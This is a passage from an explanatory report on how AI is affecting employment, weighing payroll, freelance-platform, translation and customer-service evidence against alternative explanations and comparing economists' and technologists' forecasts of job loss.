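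The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) found that advertisements for jobs exposed to AI began to fall that year, before ChatGPT's release, and argued that higher interest rates fit the timing better than AI does. Frank and colleagues (2026) also found that conditions in these jobs were worsening before then. Brookings cites both papers among its reasons for calling the evidence on AI's effect on employment inconclusive.

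Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by adding a measure of each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The table shows, in percentage points, how employment of workers aged 22 to 25 changed in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed fifth, after allowing for this and other explanations.

| What the comparison allows for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
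| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote-work advertisements and degrees together | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap for young workers. The occupations that rates affect most, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The measure of these effects comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may not capture how the 2022 rises affected software companies and banks. Better evidence is that rates have since stopped rising and later fell, while the gap kept growing until the middle of 2026.

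Interest rates could therefore have started the decline in 2022, with AI becoming the cause later. SIEPR leans towards this view. It notes that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls to an earlier version of their study, the fall in entry-level employment did not become notable until 2024, by which time models were better and more firms used them.

### The hiring boom of 2021 and 2022

Many firms, especially in technology, hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. If the young workers' gap only reflected this correction, it should be concentrated in technology. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations, their estimate of the gap hardly changed, and it shrank only slightly when they left out technology firms. These results also make it less likely that the gap came from a 2022 change in US tax law that stopped firms from deducting the full cost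 of software development at once.

In the sample that goes back to 2018, young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on those in the least exposed between 2018–19 and the middle of 2020. They have since lost about 30 points. The first 13 points of that loss, complete by about November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 took them below their 2018–19 relative position.

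A correction should have stopped once the boom was reversed, so this is a fairly strong argument against over-hiring as the main cause. The argument assumes that exposed and unexposed occupations would otherwise have kept their 2018–19 relative sizes. But exposed jobs are mostly well-paid knowledge work, and they may have been heading for slower growth for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Remote work and offshoring

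If a job can be done from home, a firm can often move it to a cheaper country. Remote work may also make beginners less valuable, because they learn more slowly without experienced colleagues nearby. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weak hiring of juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data and found that exposure to AI still predicted a falling share of young recruits.

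Lambert and Schindler defined junior workers by the seniority of their position, as recorded in online professional profiles and job advertisements, while the payroll study defined them by age. Neither definition is clearly better. An experienced nurse who retrains as a programmer is junior by position but not by age.

Jobs that people cannot do from home provide a cleaner test. Bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists are exposed to AI but usually have to work on the premises. Even in this group, employment of young workers grew more slowly in exposed occupations, so neither remote work nor offshoring can be the whole explanation. But offshoring remains harder to rule out than interest rates, because a bank can move its back-office clerks overseas even if nobody does that work at home, and none of these tests measures how many jobs American firms have created abroad.

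### Education

Controlling for education reduces the estimated gap by about half in one sample and by more than two-thirds in the other. The remaining gap is borderline statistically significant in the first sample and could easily be zero in the second. The share of the decline in young workers' employment that one attributes to AI depends mostly on how one interprets this result.

One reading is that graduates have a problem unrelated to AI, in which case the smaller estimate is the right one. The pandemic disrupted their schooling, and the demand for degrees may have been weakening for a long time. All4Ed's *BA appendix February 2026* (2026) summarises work by Cline and Kaymak, two economists at the Cleveland Federal Reserve. They found that the gap in unemployment between young graduates and young people with only a high school education is now the narrowest since the late 1970s. Graduates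 had been finding jobs more slowly for decades before the pandemic or AI.

The other reading is that AI affects people through their education. Language models are best at the knowledge that universities teach from books, so controlling for education removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. The two readings are hard to separate in the data because the occupations most exposed to AI overlap so much with those that employ many graduates. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has more than 35 per cent graduates.

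Worse universities should have little effect on jobs that few graduates do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, in occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees, employment of young workers grew in the jobs least exposed to AI and fell in the most exposed. The difference was visible up to the age of 30. In occupations where more than 70 per cent have degrees, employment of young workers fell overall and exposure made little difference. A general problem with degrees seems to explain much of that decline, but it cannot explain the decline in exposed jobs that few graduates do.

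Young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19 per cent in the states where people use Claude most, with the smallest decline in the states where people use it least. This is consistent with AI reducing employment, although the states that adopt it first may differ in other ways, such as how many technology companies they have.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

Job losses look much more dramatic in company announcements than in any of these datasets. Broady and colleagues list several announcements from 2026. Meta planned to dismiss 10 per cent of its staff while reorganising its work around AI. Oracle began cuts that could affect 20,000 to 30,000 of its 162,000 employees as it spent more on data centres. Employers announced a total of 300,749 job cuts in the first four months of the year, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas.

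That total covers job cuts made for any reason. Over a full year it would come to about 900,000 jobs, or roughly 0.5 per cent of American employment. In an ordinary year before the pandemic, 11 per cent of private-sector jobs disappeared.

Many of the job cuts are not cases of AI replacing workers. Challenger's report suggested that technology companies may be cutting jobs to fund AI even where AI is not doing the work. A company that dismisses salespeople to pay for a data centre would probably have made the same cuts to pay for a different investment. SIEPR thinks some other layoffs are reversing over-hiring during the pandemic.

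Managers also have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. Investors keep asking how companies will save money with AI, and as Brookings points out, chief executives find it easier to credit AI for layoffs than to admit they hired too many people. The investor Marc Andreessen has called AI the "silver bullet excuse" for firms that were overstaffed anyway. His firm invests heavily in AI companies, so he has an interest in AI not being blamed.

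In the payroll data, departures from jobs exposed to AI have not risen relative to other jobs, which suggests that AI has not caused a large wave of layoffs. Human resources managers likewise report that AI mostly leads firms to merge positions and leave vacancies unfilled, according to SIEPR. But the payroll records count resignations as well as layoffs, and workers have been quitting less often, so a fall in resignations could hide a rise in layoffs. Hyman and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using claims for unemployment benefits in California, which mostly come from people who lost their jobs involuntarily. They found signs that layoffs have become more common among college-educated workers in exposed occupations, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe that evidence as only suggestive.

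## Whether frictions explain the record, and what economists now expect

By late 2026 AI could do a large part of office work, yet total employment had held up. The clearest loss was the 19 per cent gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers in jobs exposed to AI. This record looks like the slow replacement that economists expected, but frictions are only one of four explanations for it, and each implies something different about the next few years.

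### Four accounts of one record

The friction account is that AI can do the work, but cost, reorganisation, law and liability hold firms back. A more sceptical account is that AI does the work less well than its makers claim, so firms have little worth adopting. Machines may also have taken over many tasks while lower prices led customers to buy more, so firms still need workers. Or the effect on jobs may be delayed and then arrive suddenly, because firms are still redesigning their work, as in the productivity J-curve, or waiting until AI can do several linked tasks at once, as in the O-ring model.

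| Account | What it predicts that the others do not |
| --- | --- |
| Frictions | Among tasks that AI does equally well, people lose work first where adopting AI is easiest |
| Weak technology | People lose little work even where adoption is easy, and customers who try AI come back to people |
| Growing demand | People keep as much paid work as before in services where AI does many of the tasks, because sales rise |
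| Lag before a sudden change | Employment holds steady, then falls steeply within a year or two, though no rule or price has changed much |

Different accounts can be true in different occupations. The lag account is the hardest to test, because any period with little job loss is compatible with it. The best test of the other three is work with few frictions. If AI can do that work and customers don't want much more of it, the people who do it should already have lost a good deal of business.

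### Why freelancers are the best test

Replacing freelancers on platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr involves almost no friction. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* calls them the workers "with the least friction". A client can replace a freelancer by not posting the next job, with no severance or personnel process. The job is usually one well-defined task, such as a blog post or a logo, and needs little knowledge of the client's business. The finished work arrives as a file, so the client can easily compare it with a chatbot's output.

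Online freelancers held more than 160 million accounts by 2021, according to *AI and Jobs* (2023), which also argues that short contracts make these workers especially vulnerable to disruption by AI.

### The first studies of freelance work

The early studies compare freelance work that ChatGPT could do with work that it could not, before and after its release. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu did this with job posts on a leading platform. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports that posts for writing and coding fell by 21 per cent relative to more manual work within eight months, and that posts for image creation fell by 17 per cent after image generators arrived. Comparing the two kinds of work removes the effect of changes across the whole platform. For example, if manual posts had grown from 100 to 110 while writing and coding posts fell from 100 to 87, the relative fall would be 21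 per cent.

Individual freelancers lost less at first. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, Hui and colleagues found that freelancers exposed to AI in writing-related services got 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned 5 per cent less. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that some freelancers left the platforms, but demand fell further than supply, so each remaining job attracted more bids. Many tried to move into programming, although demand was falling there too.

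Freelance web developers gained after ChatGPT's release, while freelance translators did worse. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that Teutloff and colleagues found demand for writing and translation fell most for short jobs. In machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices.

These results are dated, because they describe the effect of models much weaker than today's. But they show that an effect can appear within months when nothing slows it.

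### What has happened since

In the longest follow-up, Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, tracked 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the most exposed categories fell by about 7 per cent, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). A freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings together became 7.8 per cent less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful, and demand moved towards cheaper freelancers.

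Seven per cent is surprisingly small compared with the early figure of 21 per cent, given how much the models improved. The two studies may be measuring different things, since a small job that a client now gives to a chatbot never becomes a contract, and a category can still contain many large projects.

Counts of job posts look much worse. The data firm Vollna examined more than 2.2 million Upwork posts from 2025 and found that posts fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, including by 32 per cent in writing, 27 per cent in IT and networking and 20 per cent in translation, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. Entry-level projects fell by 29.3 per cent in the first half of 2026, but the whole market fell by 19.1 per cent, so entry-level work shrank by about 13 per cent relative to the market.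 AI may have caused some of the general decline, but clients may also have moved to other platforms or cut their budgets.

New work has appeared as well. The number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90 per cent in a year, while the average contract paid 13 per cent less, so total pay rose by about 65 per cent. A freelancer who writes product descriptions may not be able to do this work, and clients asked for expert experience on nearly half of the AI-related IT projects.

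### What firms spent instead

Stevens (2026), who works at Ramp, used its data in *Payrolls to Prompts* to track what thousands of firms paid to freelance marketplaces and to OpenAI and Anthropic between 2021 and 2025. The marketplaces' share of all spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 per cent, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85 per cent. Total spending on the marketplaces has been shrinking since the third quarter of 2024. More than half of the firms that used them in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

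The last figure is less striking than it sounds, because many firms hire a freelancer for a single project and would have stopped anyway. Stevens therefore compared firms that had depended heavily on freelancers with firms that had used them little. By late 2025 the marketplaces' share of spending had fallen 15 percentage points more at the most dependent firms. Their spending on AI had also risen more, by about 3 cents for every dollar they no longer spent on freelancers, compared with 30 cents at moderately dependent firms.

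The 3-cent figure probably exaggerates the saving. It excludes the time employees now spend prompting the AI and checking its output, and some of the money no longer spent on freelancers may have paid for work the firm dropped. A firm that gave freelancers 75% of its budget in one quarter was also probably at an unusual peak, and would have spent less later even without AI. Stevens found a sign of this in his data, where the firms most dependent on freelancers were already spending unusually large amounts before ChatGPT. Still, the early studies of job posts also suggest that AI replaced freelancers, and interest rates or the end of the hiring boom don't easily explain why writing jobs fell so much more than manual ones.

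Experience seems to protect people less on platforms than in firms. In the payroll data, experienced workers in exposed jobs kept pace with everyone else. Hui and colleagues found that top-rated freelancers in exposed work lost more than the others. An experienced writer has much the same skills in either place, so some of the protection must come from the employer. An employee knows the firm's customers, does other tasks besides writing, and is costly to dismiss.

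### Translators

Translation is the oldest case, because good free software arrived long before ChatGPT. In *Lost in translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared US areas where people took up Google Translate's phone app quickly with areas where they did not. Translator employment fell in the higher-use areas relative to the others. In an essay for Convoco, Frey, who also co-authored the 47 per cent estimate, estimates the loss at about 28,000 translator jobs between 2010 and 2023, compared with what the US would otherwise have had. The US had about 75,000 translators in 2024, so the shortfall is roughly a quarter.

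The figure is rough because it scales up local differences to the whole country, but its timing is useful. Translators can deliver their work by email, and few clients need a licensed translator, but for more than ten years machine translation only slowed the growth of their employment. The decline came later, when the software improved. Translators' share of US employment is now almost 20 per cent below its peak, and their pay has slipped, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' counts, which stop at 2024, show a smaller fall in their share of about 7 per cent since 2019.

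Growing demand did not save these jobs. Frey notes that the translation industry's revenue grew from $33.5 billion to $37 billion, but machines did much of the additional work.

### Customer service by text

Customer service by text should be nearly as easy to automate as translation, but a firm has to connect the AI to its records, and its staff are employees. The evidence is also thinner and more mixed. In 2024 the Swedish payments firm Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. It later wanted some people back to improve the service. Both announcements are among the sources of *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, along with three forecasts by the research firm Gartner:

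- In 2022, that conversational AI would cut contact centres' labour costs by $80 billion in 2026.
- In 2025, that AI agents would resolve 80 per cent of common customer service problems without a person by 2029.
- In January 2026, that by 2030 generative AI would cost more for each problem it resolved than a human agent abroad.

The last two predictions can both come true, since a system may be able to do the work and still cost more than a worker in Manila. The 2022 forecast is due now, and the savings it predicted look unlikely. US employment of customer service representatives was only about 7 per cent lower in 2024 than in 2019, and part of that fall may be due to firms moving call centres abroad.

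Firms that buy AI have not obviously stopped hiring these workers. In Ramp's study of firms that adopted AI, those that spent the most on it added staff mainly in entry-level roles, including customer service. But they spent only about $33 a month per employee, and *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) casts doubt on whether such modest spending caused the growth.

### Which account fits

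The losses are larger and faster where frictions are few, as the friction account predicts. Freelance writing and coding posts fell by a fifth relative to other freelance work in eight months, whereas total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations in the payroll data was still 4 per cent higher in June 2026 than when ChatGPT appeared. Weak technology can't fully explain why employment has held up elsewhere, at least for writing, translation and simple code. Growing demand has not made up for the losses of freelancers who do such work.

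Comparing freelancers with employees does not isolate the effect of frictions, however. Freelance jobs are easy to hand to AI partly because they are single tasks that someone has already separated from the rest of a job. The weak bundles that Garicano and colleagues describe would lose work first even without adoption costs or laws. Frictions and the bottleneck tasks inside a job can both protect employees, and none of these studies separates the two effects.

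Some of the lost freelance work may also have moved inside firms. A marketing manager who used to buy blog posts from a freelancer can now write them with ChatGPT. If so, the freelancers' losses don't mean that employees will lose work too, and the extra tasks may even have helped keep employees busy.

For other freelance work, weak technology remains the better explanation. In October 2025 the best AI agent could complete only 2.5 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, many of which were in design, video and architecture, and video and animation work had held up well on Upwork. But that explanation is losing force as AI agents improve. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent, roughly double the 21.3 per cent of its own Opus 5.5 and the 20.8 per cent of GPT-6 Astra (Hinchcliffe 2026, *The Looming Labor Cliff*). If weak technology was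 protecting designers and animators, they should start losing work in 2027.

### How the economists' own forecasts have done

Economists who expected slow replacement seldom said how slow, so their forecasts are hard to prove wrong. They were right about total employment, since by 2024 the US already had more jobs than the Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected for 2029. Bessen expected AI to automate occupations only partly for ten or twenty years after 2019, and that has held so far. Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.07 per cent a year to productivity growth up to 2034, so it is too early to judge his forecast.

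Economists were much less accurate about what machines would be able to do. Autor based his 2015 forecast on how hard it was to automate flexibility and judgement, but office software can now do tasks that require them. Economists also expected long delays everywhere, but freelance writers lost work within months. Their main conclusion, that AI would replace workers slowly, has held up even though one of the main reasons for it was wrong. It now depends more on the remaining reasons than it did in 2015.

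Surveys of workers also show small direct losses. In a poll of 1,250 employed Americans, about 3 per cent had lost a job to AI between 2023 and 2026, 6 per cent had moved into a role that AI created, and 9 per cent had received a promotion linked to AI, according to Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). The poll left out people who had lost a job and not found another, so the 3 per cent figure is too low, though probably not by much, with unemployment at 4 per cent.

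### How opinion moved in 2026

In April 2026 the New York Times reported that economists had begun to take large job losses seriously (reprinted in the Oman Observer as *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, 2026). Most still saw little effect in the data. Daniel Rock, one of the originators of the J-curve, said he didn't think AI had hit the labour market yet, "but I think it's coming". Imas was sceptical when ChatGPT came out but changed his mind in late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that worked through problems step by step. Molly Kinder of Brookings realised she no longer needed students to do her basic research.

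Others changed their expectations less. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, thought the debate paid too much attention to what the technology could do, and pointed out that hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have digitised them. In its review of the research, Brookings argues that any lasting effect would probably take years to show up. It also warns of a "narrator's bias", which could apply to Kinder's example, because researchers and journalists can see AI doing their own work and may assume that everyone else's is equally exposed.

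*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives a more systematic picture, based on a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, the economists gave a 47 per cent chance to moderate progress by 2030, meaning AI that completes five-day coding tasks and robots that do basic household tasks. They gave a 14 per cent chance to a rapid scenario in which AI outperforms people at many tasks and runs companies as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial work faster than people.

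The survey asked what would happen to the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was 62.6 per cent in 2025.

| Median economist's forecast, participation rate | 2030 | 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Given their own view of AI progress | Close to trend | 58% |
| In the rapid scenario | 59.1% | 55% |

The Congressional Budget Office projects that about 62.2 per cent of adults will be in the labour force in 2050, and even the economists' ordinary forecast is roughly four percentage points lower. In the rapid scenario, they attributed about half of the decline in participation to AI, equivalent to 10 million jobs by 2050, but expected unemployment of only about 6 per cent. Their 80 per cent range for participation in 2050 was wide, from 45.5 to 61 per cent.

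These are mild consequences for machines that can do nearly everything in a factory or a home. The median answer makes sense only if frictions, new tasks or a preference for human work would keep people employed after the technical need for them had gone. Some economists cited slow diffusion, scarce energy and the years it takes to build data centres, but these explain a delay until 2030 much better than one until 2050. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive, so faster progress alone is unlikely to settle the argument.

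### Forecasts of rapid loss, and when they fall due

Technologists' forecasts since 2023 are far more dramatic, and the deadlines for the best known have not yet passed. In 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI "could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs", in the wording of Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026). He also thought unemployment might reach 10 to 20 per cent within five years.

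| Who and when | Forecast | Due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go, with unemployment at 10–20 per cent | 2030 |
| Vinod Khosla, technology investor, 2025 | AI will replace 80 per cent of jobs | 2030 |
| Boston Consulting Group, 2026 | AI will "reshape" more than half of US jobs and replace far fewer | 2028–29 |
| Elon Musk | In a benign future, "probably none of us will have a job" | No date |

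Amodei said "could", so his forecast can't strictly be wrong, but its unemployment range is specific enough to check. With today's labour force, 10 per cent unemployment means about 17 million people out of work, compared with 6.9 million in November 2026. To reach that by May 2030, five years after he spoke, unemployment would now have to rise by about 250,000 people a month. It rose faster than that in the recession after 2007, so the forecast is still possible, but unemployment fell over the past year.

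The part of the prediction about entry-level jobs has more support, because young people in exposed jobs have already fallen behind other young workers. But the gap is 19 per cent, far short of the predicted half, and several economists attribute part of it to causes other than AI.

Khosla's forecast is much harder to defend. Replacing 80 per cent of about 170 million American jobs by the end of 2030 would mean losing almost 3 million a month, starting now. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon made a similar forecast in 1965, when he wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. Even as a claim only about what machines could do, his forecast was at least four decades too early.

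### Whether people set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept much of what the technologists say about AI but reject their timetable. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than progress in capabilities will.

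Kapoor and colleagues sort views of AI by whether they take its potential seriously and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks that can delay its effects. In their view, many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics take only the potential seriously, while people who want to protect existing professions take only the bottlenecks seriously. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously, and they treat bottlenecks as something to study and often to remove. If AI designs drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years, for example, they would ask whether trials can be made faster and how regulators should change.

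This matters for employment forecasts because the length of the delay depends on what governments and firms choose to do. If a country reformed its rules and its firms reorganised quickly, it would see both the benefits and the displacement of workers earlier.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is as capable as test scores suggest. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with a checkable answer and its performance on open-ended ones. In their own trial, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote. Epoch AI had a similar result with its own work in November, when none of six leading models met its standard for employees. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that tests such as the Remote Labor Index use well-defined, self-contained tasks, so a high score would not mean that AI could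 do all the work of a profession.

### Agents that can do a whole job

The strongest argument against a slow pace is that most frictions come from automating jobs piece by piece. A firm that automates three tasks out of ten has to redesign the job, connect new software to old records, and decide who does the other seven. An AI agent that could do all ten would use the same programs through the same screens as the worker it replaced, read the same manuals, and report to the same manager. The firm would have to reorganise no more than it does when it hires someone new, and no remaining human task would slow down the rest of the job. A new competitor could also use agents from its first day.

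The firm would not have to dismiss anyone either. If the electricity company started with 100 call-centre workers, lost a fifth of those remaining each year and filled every vacancy with AI agents, about 51 people would be left after three years.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a small labour market in which AI workers compete with people for whole jobs. When an AI worker costs 70 per cent of a human wage, unemployment rises by 4.1 percentage points. Firms grow from 250 positions to 312 because labour has become cheaper, but AI holds about a third of the jobs at the end. Of the people dismissed, 94 per cent find work again at some point. People lose about 12 jobs in total, and they still lose 5 if firms can't dismiss anyone, because AI workers apply several times as often and win the openings. A law against layoffs would therefore protect people who have jobs but do little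 for those looking for one, which resembles the pattern among young Americans since 2022.

The simulation assumes that AI can do the whole job, which is the point in dispute. It also leaves out legal limits. A hospital could not give a radiologist's job to an agent, however capable, and someone would still have to answer for an agent's mistakes in an accounts department. But most office jobs have no such protection. Jones and Tonetti's simulations have no digital workers, and the scarcity of people keeps growth slow. Coey thinks AI in software engineering is already becoming something like the missing digital workers.

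Kapoor and colleagues could reply that a manager takes months to trust a new colleague, and that firms would take even longer to trust a new kind of colleague. This is probably right for the first agents. It is less convincing for later ones, because a firm that has seen an agent do a job well for a year can make as many copies as it likes without having to learn to trust each one.
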